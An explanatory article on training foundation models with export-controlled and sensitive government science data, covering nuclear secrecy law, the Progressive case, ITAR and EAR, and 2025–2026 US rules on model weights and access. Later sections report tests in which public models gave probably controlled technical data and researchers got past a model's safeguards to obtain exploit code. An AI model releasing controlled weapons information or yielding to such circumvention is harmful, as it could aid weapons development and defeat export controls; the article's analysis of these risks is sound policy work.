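# Should foundation models be trained on export-controlled and sensitive government science data?

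## What sensitive science data is, and what a model learns from it

A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The best-known ones learned mainly from text on the public internet, but the same methods work on protein sequences, satellite images and the output of physics simulations. Governments hold a great deal of unpublished data of these kinds. The United States keeps decades of measurements and simulations at its Department of Energy's national laboratories, three of which (Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore) look after the country's nuclear weapons. Training a model on the restricted part of this data might make it more useful for science, but the model might also reveal dangerous information to people who don't have access to the data.

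The question became practical in 2025, when the One Big Beautiful Bill Act gave the department $150 million through 2026 to build AI models with industry, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Meanwhile, some developers of biological models have excluded even publicly available virus data from training.

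### The kinds of data

"Sensitive" takes in several legal categories, and also some data that anyone can get.

| Kind of data | What limits access | A harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Classified information | An official has judged that disclosure could damage national security | Sharp satellite photographs of Arctic sea ice |
| Restricted Data | The Atomic Energy Act makes information on nuclear weapons and materials secret | Output of a laser-fusion simulation code, since declassified |
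| Controlled technical data | Export rules can require authorisation before a foreign person sees it | A supercomputer maker's unpublished design information |
| Controlled unclassified information | A law or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect it | Where to find rare fossils in a national park |
| Controlled-access human genetic data | Researchers must apply, and must keep to what the donors agreed to | A study volunteer's gene variant for digesting milk |
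| Open but hazardous pathogen data | Usually nothing; the worry is what a model could learn from it | The genome of a common-cold virus |

The rules for classified information come from President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An official may classify only information that the government owns or controls, and must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do. The three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, reflect increasing degrees of damage. Scientific information can be classified if it relates to national security, but the order excludes basic research with no clear link to it.

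Secret files can contain ordinary science, such as photographs of sea ice. In 1999 scientists asked the intelligence agencies to photograph the summer ice at fixed sites in the Arctic. The agencies later made several hundred copies at a resolution of about one metre, coarse enough to declassify. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, urged their release in the 2009 report *Scientific Value of Arctic Sea Ice Imagery Derived Products*, because no other data showed the ice melting and refreezing in such detail. Presumably the originals were secret because they revealed how much detail the satellites could capture. A model trained on the coarser copies could learn about ice but very little about the satellites.

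Restricted Data has its own statute. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* entry defines it as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. Read literally, this covers every civilian nuclear power station, but the government has declassified whole subject areas over the years, including civil power reactors and fuel reprocessing, according to a 1990s report from the National Academies.

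In December 1993 the department also decided to declassify parts of Livermore's laser fusion programme. In announcing the decision, it noted that researchers abroad were already publishing work that often duplicated the secret American results, as Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994) reported. The example in the table comes from Matthew Moury's *Declassification Determination*, in which a senior department official removed the output of the fusion code LASNEX from Restricted Data, so long as the simulated target was itself unclassified. Restrictions reflect judgements made at a particular time, and a model may still be in use after a restriction is lifted.

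In the export rules for military equipment, eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data* defines technical data as the information needed to design, build, operate or repair that equipment, such as blueprints and plans. The definition excludes general principles taught in schools and universities, and information in the public domain. Civilian technology has export rules too, and they apply even in laboratories that do no secret work. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory publishes most of its findings, but it warns staff that its supercomputers contain proprietary Cray technology that foreign nationals may not access without an export licence. Showing that technology to a foreign colleague inside the laboratory can count as an export.

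Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is the broadest category. The National Archives' *CUI Glossary* defines it as unclassified information that the government, or someone acting for it, creates or possesses, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to safeguard. Information about the fossils falls under the National Archives' *CUI Category* for national park resources. The *CUI Registry* also covers information on nuclear reactors, materials and security, so a reactor document can be unclassified and still closed to the public.

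The data in the last two rows is sensitive mostly for reasons other than secrecy. Genetic records need protection for the sake of the people they describe. Pathogen genomes are in public databases because vaccine makers and epidemiologists need them, and concern about training models on them is fairly new.

### How a model takes data in

Training changes a model's weights, the initially random numbers that turn an input into an output. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a program feeds the model text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The usual measure of error, the loss, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, and about 1.39 if it was one in four. The program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this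 over trillions of tokens. Models of DNA and proteins learn in much the same way, from the letters of a sequence.

Continued pretraining takes a model that has already been trained and trains it further, in the same way, on new data. *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) describes a project at the National Nuclear Security Administration's (NNSA) three weapons laboratories. The team started with Llama 3 models, whose weights Meta had released, and trained them on about 2 billion tokens of research papers published after December 2023, when the models' original training data ended. Sandia's first batch of internal data was about 150 million tokens, which would be a tiny fraction of the training data in a full pretraining run.

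Fine-tuning uses a smaller dataset, often questions paired with good answers, to change what a model knows or how it behaves. In *From Pilots to Production*, Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues (2026) report a run in which four Energy Department supercomputers fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on chemistry tasks. Each site trained on different tasks and shared only its weights, which a central server combined, a method called federated learning. Over eight rounds, the loss on test questions fell from 1.39 to 0.37. If the loss is defined in the usual way, the typical probability that the model gave to the right token rose from about 25% to about 69%.

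Retrieval lets a model use documents without changing its weights. A search program finds documents relevant to the question, and the model reads them and answers. The owner can delete a document the next day, or limit the search to documents the person asking is cleared to see. Pasting a document into a chat works similarly, provided that the developer does not later train on the conversation. Sandia National Laboratories set up its own copy of ChatGPT this way. *SandiaAI chat* explains that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI receives the questions and that the tool does not learn from them, so staff may give it certain kinds of sensitive information.

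Retrieval, however, requires access to the documents themselves, which the laboratories cannot easily share, even with one another. Carlson gives this as a reason to train a model instead, so that the laboratories can share the model without sharing the data.

### What stays in the weights

A trained model's weights hold mostly general patterns, such as how a kind of equation behaves or which properties of a material go together. They also hold some memorised text, which the model can reproduce word for word or nearly so. Passages repeated many times in the training data are the most likely to be memorised, and the amount memorised varies with the model and the data. Kotevska and colleagues warn that weight updates and outputs can leak sensitive information even when the data never leaves its site.

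A model can go beyond the separate items in its training data because it combines them. The chemistry model that learned from all four sites did better than any site's own model. This is modest evidence, since a model trained on every kind of task should beat one trained on a single kind, and it shows pooling of knowledge more than discovery. But pooling is enough to cause trouble. Under Executive Order 13526, officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that no single item reveals and that would itself qualify for classification. Officials can look for such a connection by reading the compilation, but nobody can yet examine a model's weights and list every connection they would support.

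A model also retains less than its training data contains. Facts that appeared only once or twice may leave no usable trace, and later training can overwrite what the model learned earlier. Some material never reaches the model. The weapons laboratories' models take in only text so far, and Carlson lists equations, figures and references among the difficulties in preparing scientific papers for them. In many physics papers, the equations and figures are the main content.

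The laboratories hope their model can learn from the shared data without memorising it. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* says research will continue into making sure the model does "not memorize or replicate the shared data but still understand it". This is the right aim for a hospital patient's genome, because the harm comes from revealing the individual record. It gives much less protection to weapons science or research on dangerous pathogens, because the understanding is a large part of what those restrictions are meant to guard, and a model could reveal that understanding without having memorised any text.

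### The case for training and the case against

The first argument for training is that this data is not on the internet, so models trained on the internet have not learned it. Siva Rajamanickam, who leads the weapons laboratories' project, told Sandia Lab News that commercial language models "often fall short" on questions relevant to the NNSA's mission. Rajamanickam is building the alternative, however, and the article gives no test scores. General models have also improved quickly since, but even a very capable model cannot supply a measurement that was never published and that it cannot work out for itself. The National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025) likewise says that commercial models may underperform where accuracy is critical, as in reactor kinetics or the control of a fusion plasma, though it adds that they can be good starting points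 for fine-tuning. CSIS points to the amount of data the laboratories hold. They have decades of archived results, many of them never organized, and their supercomputers can simulate ageing materials or advanced reactors at a scale that nobody else matches. Few people will ever read most of this, but a model could, and it could apply the results of a forgotten experiment to a new problem.

The case against training on sensitive data is that it turns guarded files into something people can copy and search, and that can never be fully recovered. Carlson puts one copy of a 70-billion-weight Llama model at about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. CSIS counts unreleased weights and training data among the high-value targets for foreign hackers, and warns that each new partner with access gives them another way in. A thief who steals paper files must still find the important page and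 understand it, whereas anyone who can run a model can use it to find and explain the material. The National Academies see the danger as acute when models trained on sensitive nuclear, grid or materials data circulate without safeguards. Executive Order 13526 lets the government reclassify information it has declassified and released only if, among other conditions, it can reasonably recover it. The government can sometimes recover paper, but it has no hope of recovering weights from thousands of private computers. Even a developer who holds the only copy of a model has no simple way to remove one document from it.

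### Three choices and four questions

"Should foundation models be trained on this data?" sounds like a yes-or-no question, but it runs together three different choices.

A developer could train a general public model on the data. Every copy of the model would then contain the knowledge, and only the model's refusals and the company's monitoring would keep the public from getting it.

A laboratory could instead train a separate model inside an enclave, a closed computing environment approved for data at that level of sensitivity, and let only authorised staff use it. Kotevska and colleagues report that the weapons laboratories have already moved their training system onto classified machines and used it to train models on their own proprietary data. Most of the arguments for training on sensitive data support an enclave model about as well as a public one. Many of the arguments against training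 are weaker when the model stays in an enclave, though theft and misuse by insiders remain risks.

Alternatively, developers could leave the data out of training altogether. Secret data is excluded by default, but developers must filter out hazardous pathogen data that is openly available, because they will collect it whenever they gather public sequences in bulk. A model can still use the excluded data through retrieval.

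Someone can sensibly favour an enclave for reactor data, filtering for viruses and public training for sea ice. A single institution can also make two of these choices at once, with a filtered model for the public and an unfiltered one behind a locked door. To judge any particular case, it helps to ask four things:

1. **What data?** The legal category matters, and so does whether the harm would come from a leaked record or from a general skill.
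2. **Which model?** Training a new model, continuing the pretraining of an old one and fine-tuning it lightly can leave very different amounts of the data behind. A model that only reads documents keeps none of them.
3. **Where are the weights?** They may be in an enclave, on a company's servers or free for anyone to download, and only in the last case has the owner lost all chance of withdrawing the model.
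4. **Who may query it?** A company can guard its weights closely and still let almost anyone ask the model questions. Once the weights are public, whoever downloads them decides.

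## Nuclear secrets in law: the Progressive case and Restricted Data

US law on nuclear secrets predates foundation models by decades, and it may apply even to a model whose developer never had a secret file. The Atomic Energy Act created the legal category of Restricted Data. An Energy Department regulation under the same Act, 10 CFR Part 810, controls transfers of unclassified civilian nuclear technology to foreigners. The best-known court test of the secrecy rules, a 1979 case over an article in *The Progressive*, ended before a final judgment.

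### Information that is "born secret"

Restricted Data is secret by default, whereas most classified information becomes secret only when an official decides that disclosing it would do damage. The Act's definition covers "all data" on the nuclear subjects it lists, except what the government has declassified or moved to another category. It applies regardless of who produced the data or how.

Lawyers call this information "born secret". Zhang and Henderson write in *AI "Born Secret"?* that it is classified from the moment it is created, whether by a government laboratory, a private company or a student. Their example of such a student is John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources in 1976. They say the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

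The Energy Department applies the Act through eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), known as Part 1045, which is milder than the slogan suggests. New information that fits the definition counts as secret only until the department's Director of Classification rules on it. The director must consider, among other things, how widely known the information is and whether publishing it would benefit the public, and may not classify it if there is significant doubt about the need. Basic science and most civilian reactor technology are presumed unclassified, while detailed weapon designs are presumed classified.

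Information from private sources has a separate procedure. Only the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary can classify it, in writing, and the department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, though it need not give details. If a company's discovery is "born secret", it isn't obvious why the Secretary has to sign anything. Perhaps the company must treat the discovery as secret until the Secretary decides, but Part 1045 does not specify this, and a company that doesn't realise what it has found would have no reason to ask.

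Part 1045 may not be permanent. In May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) listed it among the regulations that could lawfully be given a conditional expiry date. The Act would remain in force if Part 1045 expired.

### The Progressive case

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. On 27 February 1979 the department received a copy from the magazine, with a request to check its technical accuracy. Officials replied that a significant part was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite that part so the rest could be published. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March. This account follows the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*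 (1979).

The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the information in public sources, and that other countries already had it or could get it. The government disputed this, saying that the article contained a core of material that nobody had published before. It also argued more broadly that facts from the public domain can become secret when someone has "drawn together, synthesized and collated" them, which would mean that Morland could have created a secret just by researching public sources well.

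Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction, blocking publication until a trial. He found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources, and relied partly on the physicist Hans Bethe, who had sworn that much of the text ought to be classified. Warren also gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones, ask the right questions and make the right guesses. He compared this with the work of G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

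Warren reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its rights but could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war, which could not be undone. He added that the public did not need technical details to debate nuclear policy. His comparison of the two mistakes is persuasive in a case about hydrogen bombs, but it would also favour the government in almost any case where the feared harm is large enough, however unlikely. However, Warren also required the government to show that the harm would be direct, immediate and irreparable.

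Before issuing the injunction, the judge offered both sides a panel of five mediators, but the offer did not lead to a settlement. The Federation of American Scientists had suggested settling out of court, warning that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA.

The injunction did not keep the information secret for long. Other newspapers published it, the government gave up, and the article appeared in November 1979, according to *United States v. Progressive Inc*, an entry in Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia of the First Amendment. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit had dismissed the appeal on 1 October in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979).

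### What the case left undecided

A preliminary injunction means the judge thought the government was likely to win, but the case never went to trial. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling.

It is still unclear whether the Constitution lets the government use the Act against a publisher. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought his case was different because the Pentagon Papers were historical and because Congress had passed a specific statute on nuclear data, but a higher court might have disagreed.

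Even the statute's meaning is open to argument. The Act forbids people to communicate, transmit or disclose Restricted Data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. Warren held that this prohibition covers printing the data in a magazine. James Goodale, writing in the New York Law Journal, objected that national security statutes typically distinguish "communicate" from "publish", and that the government had already lost this argument in the Pentagon Papers case.

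The case also did not settle whether facts that are all public can become secret when assembled. Warren found unpublished concepts in the article, so he could rule for the government without deciding the point. Part 1045 answers the question for the department's own reviewers. They may classify a document if two unclassified facts, combined in a specific way, make a classified statement. They may also classify a large collection of unclassified items if its selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value. This practice is settled for officials and contractors, but the appeal court never decided whether the government can use the same reasoning to stop a private writer who used only public sources from publishing.

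### Civilian nuclear technology under Part 810

The Act also bars Americans from helping to produce special nuclear material abroad unless the Energy Secretary authorises it. The Department of Energy enforces this through Part 810, which covers unclassified technology and assistance for reactors and the nuclear fuel cycle, according to its *Part 810 Conference*. A transfer can be a document, an electronic file or just expertise. The department's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the rule covers power reactors because they produce plutonium as a by-product.

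Part 810 differs from Restricted Data mainly in that its restrictions depend on who receives the information. An American engineer may share reactor designs with an American colleague without any authorisation. If the colleague is a Chinese citizen, the law treats the disclosure as an export to China, known as a deemed export, even if both work in the same office in Ohio. Restricted Data is closed to Americans too unless they have been cleared for it. The two regimes are meant to fit together. Training slides from the Department of Energy (2019) explicitly exclude Restricted Data from a Part 810 definition that deals with enrichment and reprocessing.

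Part 810 is also much easier to satisfy. The Secretary has authorised most transfers to a list of approved countries in advance, and added Thailand in May 2026, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. Transfers to other countries need case-by-case approval, as do transfers of enrichment or reprocessing technology to any country. The maximum civil penalty for a violation was $112,131 in 2022, and wilful violators can also go to prison. Public information and fundamental research are exempt. Separate export rules cover defence and dual-use technology.

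If a reactor company fine-tunes a model on its unpublished designs, its American staff could query the model freely, but an answer that gave those designs to a foreign engineer would presumably be a transfer under Part 810. The rule exempts public information, but the Department of Energy warns that a non-public analysis of public documents may itself be covered. A model used to turn published reactor filings into a confidential report for a foreign utility might therefore produce controlled technology from open sources. Universities face less risk because the department treats research on modelling a new reactor as exempt if the university will publish all the results, though the exemption can disappear once a sponsor has the right to withhold some of them.

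### What the law would mean for a model

Under the Act's definition, a model trained only on open text could produce Restricted Data, since the origin of the information does not matter. The examples of Morland and Phillips show that a person can get into legal trouble by producing it from open sources, and language models are good at combining scattered facts. Zhang and Henderson see a "high chance" of liability for a model that outputs nuclear weapon information synthesised from public sources.

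Zhang and Henderson's conclusion seems too confident. Their main precedent is a nonbinding preliminary ruling, and the Act punishes disclosure only by someone who intends harm or has reason to believe it will follow. On the second point, they answer that Warren more or less assumed the magazine had reason to believe harm would follow once he found the article dangerous, and that AI companies have publicly warned that their models might pose nuclear risks. A company could reply that it published those warnings along with its safeguards, and that the warnings are evidence of care as much as of knowledge. No court has ruled on either argument as applied to a model.

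It is harder to say whether the weights themselves are classified. Zhang and Henderson suggest that openly released weights might be "born secret" if users can extract nuclear secrets from them, but that if a company keeps the weights and filters the answers, perhaps only the answers would be. This distinction makes practical sense, because a public release is irreversible, but it does not fit the wording of Part 1045 very well. The eCFR text defines classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information, and filtering the answers does not change what the weights contain. It is also unclear what "contains" means for a model. One that has learned a great deal of physics might work out a secret that was nowhere in its training data, much as Taylor did from the photograph, and Part 1045 has no test for distinguishing that ability from possession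 of the secret.

The answer is clearer if a laboratory trains a model on Restricted Data itself, although it still depends on interpreting a general rule, since no ruling addresses AI. The definition of "matter" covers any representation of information in any physical form. Anyone who makes something that might contain Restricted Data must protect it at the highest level it could merit until a qualified reviewer has examined it. The weights would therefore have to stay in an enclave from the start of training, and only people cleared for the underlying data could query the model.

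It is difficult to see how the weights of a model trained on Restricted Data could ever be released. A reviewer cannot pick out the secret numbers among billions of weights the way they can cut secret paragraphs from a report. Restricted Data is also never declassified automatically with age. To release the weights, the department would have to declassify the underlying information or somehow satisfy itself that the model could not reveal it.

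The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), approved in December 2025 and amended in January 2026, requires staff to respect the markings and security controls on any data they use to train or prompt a model, and on the model's output. Staff who are unsure whether something is classified must ask a classification officer before giving it to a model. The policy does not mention Restricted Data or the status of weights. It also exempts basic and applied research, and AI that forms part of a national security system. These exemptions probably cover much of the work where the question would come up.

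Zhang and Henderson want the government to tell developers when a model raises nuclear secrecy concerns and how to test for them. That would especially help smaller companies, which are less likely to have informal contacts with the department. Part 1045 makes such conversations difficult. People with access to Restricted Data are not allowed to confirm whether something in the open literature is accurate or classified, because the confirmation could do more damage than the original text. If the same reasoning applies to a chatbot's public answers, a cleared scientist could not simply tell the developer which ones were right. Some lawyers would extend the nuclear secrecy approach to AI itself. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) treats the Atomic Energy Act as an administrative precedent for classifying AI research.

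### Is information the main barrier to a bomb?

One objection to nuclear secrecy is that it protects the wrong thing. In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, the Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon using only public information. They produced a design that the laboratory judged credible. On this view, if newcomers could do this sixty years ago, most would-be builders are stopped by the lack of fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium), which takes large industrial plants to make. Phillips held a similar view, and wanted his student design to show that the government needed stronger safeguards on plutonium.

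Warren accepted much of this. He wrote that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", and that any country would need a large, sophisticated industry and a group of skilled scientists. But he thought the article could still help a medium-sized country move faster by sparing it some blind alleys. As an example, he described how French physicists in the late 1930s left a basic idea out of their work on chain reactions, and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. He also pointed out that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb some twenty-six years after the first American one. This is weaker evidence, since a lack of money, material or desire would explain it just as well.

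The objection is convincing for a small group with no access to fissile material, because a model cannot supply any. It is weaker for governments, which can build plants to produce the material but need know-how to run them. That is why Part 1045 presumes that the details of critical production steps are Restricted Data. The experiment also ended with a design on paper, so it is little guide to how many failures the team would have had in building it.

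The experiment suggests that removing ordinary physics from a model's training data would achieve little, since so much is already in the open literature. But it does not justify training a public model on the weapons laboratories' own records. Those records include decades of results on what worked and what did not, which a newcomer could not find in a library and would otherwise need time and failed attempts to learn.

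## Export controls applied to AI models and their answers

Most sensitive technical data is unrelated to nuclear weapons or reactors, so it falls under two broader sets of US export rules rather than the rules on Restricted Data and Part 810. These broader rules suit companies that ship equipment and send drawings, and it is often unclear how they apply to an AI model that has learned from the drawings. In June 2026 the government nevertheless used one set to bar foreigners for eighteen days from accessing two AI models made by Anthropic, an American company.

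### Two sets of rules

The State Department enforces the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the weapons and other military equipment on the US Munitions List (defence articles). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods, software and know-how with possible military uses (dual-use items).

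Both regimes control information as well as equipment. The ITAR term for this information is "technical data", which includes blueprints for a defence article. Basic marketing information and general descriptions of a system do not count, according to the regulation's text on CustomsMobile. A model could tell anyone what a military radar is for, but detailed instructions for building one would probably be technical data. The EAR term is "technology", meaning information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

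ITAR is stricter than the EAR. According to Lawfare, ITAR requires exporters to get authorisation before giving technical data to almost any foreign person, whereas the EAR offer exceptions for many allied countries. Whether a transfer needs a licence under the EAR also depends heavily on who receives the information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a transfer that needs no licence for a Canadian in Canada, may need one for a South African in the United States, and may be illegal for a Russian in Russia.

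The South African's case is a deemed export, as it would be under Part 810. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the EAR treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons, so an Indian engineer with a green card can read the data without a licence, while a colleague on a temporary visa may need one. The person must actually receive something. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and that a brief look at an item is not necessarily one.

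Both regimes exclude public information but define it differently. The EAR exclude anything "published", which means available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further, including on a public website. ITAR's "public domain" exclusion covers only information available through listed channels, such as bookshops, newsstands and public libraries. Information on a website can therefore be excluded from the EAR but still controlled under ITAR. Even public information may need a licence if it is going to an embargoed country, according to Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview*.

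Fundamental research is exempt too. NASA's *ITAR DEFINITIONS* describes it as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. According to CustomsMobile, a university loses the ITAR exemption if it accepts restrictions on publishing the results, or if the government funds the research and places specific controls on access to them.

### One dataset, from training to sale

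Suppose a company in Colorado has thousands of unpublished measurements of how a lightweight composite ages in heat and damp. It wants to train a model that predicts how long parts will last. One of its engineers is an Indian citizen on a temporary visa, the cheapest computers are in Ireland, and the first customer is an aircraft repair firm in Brazil.

The company must first classify the data. If the composite was specially made for a missile, the measurements probably fall under ITAR, and the company would probably need authorisation for all three countries. If the material is instead dual-use, the EAR might require a licence for every country except Canada. Measurements from public journals are exempt, so it would help to store them separately.

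| What happens | Does the company need a licence? | How clear is the law? |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer opens the unpublished measurements | Yes, for India | Clear |
| The engineer writes training code but never sees the data | Probably not | Fairly clear |
| The company copies the dataset to Ireland | Yes | Clear |
| The company sends only the trained weights to Ireland or Brazil, or gives the engineer a copy | Only if the weights count as controlled technology | No clear answer |
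| The Brazilian customer logs in and sends questions | Not under BIS's older opinions | In dispute since June 2026 |
| The model's answer repeats an unpublished measurement | Yes, for Brazil | Fairly clear, but untested |
| The model's answer predicts how an untested composite will behave | Perhaps | No clear answer |

The weights raise the same problem as under the nuclear secrecy rules. The EAR's definition depends on whether the information is required to develop, produce or use the composite, and nobody can tell that from the weights. Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* treats the equivalent question under ITAR as unresolved. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that export controls may apply to models and their training data, which leaves a company unsure whether it can upload the weights without a licence. A cautious company would treat the weights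 like the dataset. It would then need a licence to upload them to Ireland, or it could pay more for computers at home.

A prediction about an untested composite is also difficult because the model has only just produced it, so nobody has published it. If it is good enough to help someone make a controlled material, it might be controlled technology, and the company might learn this only after the customer has read it. Classifying technical information usually takes an expert hours, according to Just Security, but the customer expects an answer in seconds.

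Access by a foreign engineer is an easier problem because universities, national laboratories and defence contractors already use technology control plans, which set out who may see what and provide for staff screening, training, access logs and audits. Just Security recommends such plans for AI companies too. These companies' internal models often lack the safeguards of the public versions, so a foreign employee may be able to get controlled information from them more easily than a customer could.

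### A test of four companies' models

The Law Reform Institute, whose researchers wrote the Just Security article, tested whether public models already produce controlled information. It worked with an ITAR expert who had analysed for the State Department whether items fell under the regime. The team asked models from four leading US developers about several categories of the Munitions List and assessed whether the answers would probably qualify as technical data. Every model produced information that probably qualified in at least one category.

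The team asked only plain questions and did not try to get around the models' safeguards, so a determined user would probably get more from the models. In other research the article cites, professional testers got past safety defences more than 70% of the time.

But the test was only a proof of concept. A model that succeeded in "at least one category" could still have failed in most of them, and the institute did not name the categories, to avoid giving others a guide to getting around ITAR. Nobody built anything to check whether the answers were correct. This matters legally as well as practically, because it is hard to see how a wrong answer could be information "required" to build a radar. The team and its expert also judged for themselves whether an answer was probably controlled, and the State Department might disagree.

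The result also doesn't show where the models got the information. A model might have memorised a controlled document that someone put online, or it might have combined harmless facts from textbooks. Removing controlled documents from the training data would help in the first case but do little in the second.

The institute gives three reasons why the exclusions for public information may not protect a model trained on the public internet. A model can combine scattered facts into something that no source contained, a similar problem to the one in the *Progressive* case. Some of the training data may not meet ITAR's narrower test of public domain. And when a model answers one person's question, it has not published the answer to the world, even if anyone could have asked. The last point seems right under the wording of the rules, but it has an odd result. A paragraph that a model repeats from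 a library book is still public, but the exclusion may no longer apply if the model rewrites the same facts more usefully.

### Who is the exporter?

Someone has to be legally responsible for an export. The engineer or the employer is responsible when an engineer emails drawings abroad, but under either regime it is not obvious who is responsible when a user in China gets controlled information from an American model.

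The institute argues that the exporter should be the company that developed the model and gave the user access. The user is the recipient, so cannot be the exporter. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending of items out of the country. The ITAR do not define the term but generally treat it in much the same way. An AI company has that control, though imperfectly, because it decides who may have an account, what the model refuses and where the service is available. Civil liability for export violations is strict, meaning the government need not prove intent, so a company would not automatically escape liability because a user had tricked the model.

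This is probably the best reading for a company that runs its own model, because nobody else in the United States can be held responsible and no other party can do much about the problem. It is harsh on a company that did not know its model could produce the information, but the Colorado company could hardly claim that, because it chose the training data itself. The institute limits its argument to closed-weight models, whose developers do not release the weights. If a developer releases the weights and someone abroad runs them on a private computer, it is much less clear that the developer controls what is sent, or that anything has left the United States since the original download.

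### The rule on model weights

Just before President Biden left office in January 2025, the government tried to control some weights directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added advanced closed-weight models to the EAR's control list under the number ECCN 4E091. (An ECCN, or Export Control Classification Number, is an entry on that list.)

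The entry covered the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, about double the figure for the most advanced models of the time, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). BIS used the amount of computing as a rough measure of a model's ability. A company would have needed a licence to send these weights anywhere in the world, unless it was from the United States or one of eighteen allied countries and territories and stored the weights securely. BIS would normally have refused licences to other companies. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the rule also applied to weights trained abroad on controlled American chips, including weights fine-tuned there.

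Open-weight models were exempt. Closed models were also exempt if they were trained with less computing than it would take to match the best open model, presumably because controlling them would have achieved little. A closed model built on an open one was exempt unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher.

The rule would have done almost nothing about models trained on sensitive data, because it depended on the amount of computing and not on what the model learned. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per weight per token. Training an open model with 70 billion weights on another 2 billion tokens, about as much text as the weapons laboratories' project used, would take

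6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10⁹) ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ operations.

That is about 30,000 times below the lower of the two limits. A company could have trained an open model on all its composite measurements without coming close to either limit, even though a very large model trained only on novels would have needed a licence.

The rule never had much effect. The Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule two days before the 15 May 2025 deadline for most companies to comply. The text stayed in the regulations until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, formally rescinded it and noted that it had "never been enforced". The rescission removed ECCN 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The main new restrictions concern advanced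 chips, including those in overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing to Chinese companies.

### The June 2026 order

By then the Commerce Department had used a different method on two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then got past some of Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. This account comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

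On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter, which the government did not publish but Bloomberg obtained. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, quotes the letter as requiring a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of either model, including deemed exports. The requirement covered foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States, and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). It shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

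The letter was an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for something. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, as Just Security noted when the news broke. This one relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

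- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows BIS to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither provision mentions AI, and the second concerns particular countries, whereas the order applied to foreigners from all of them.

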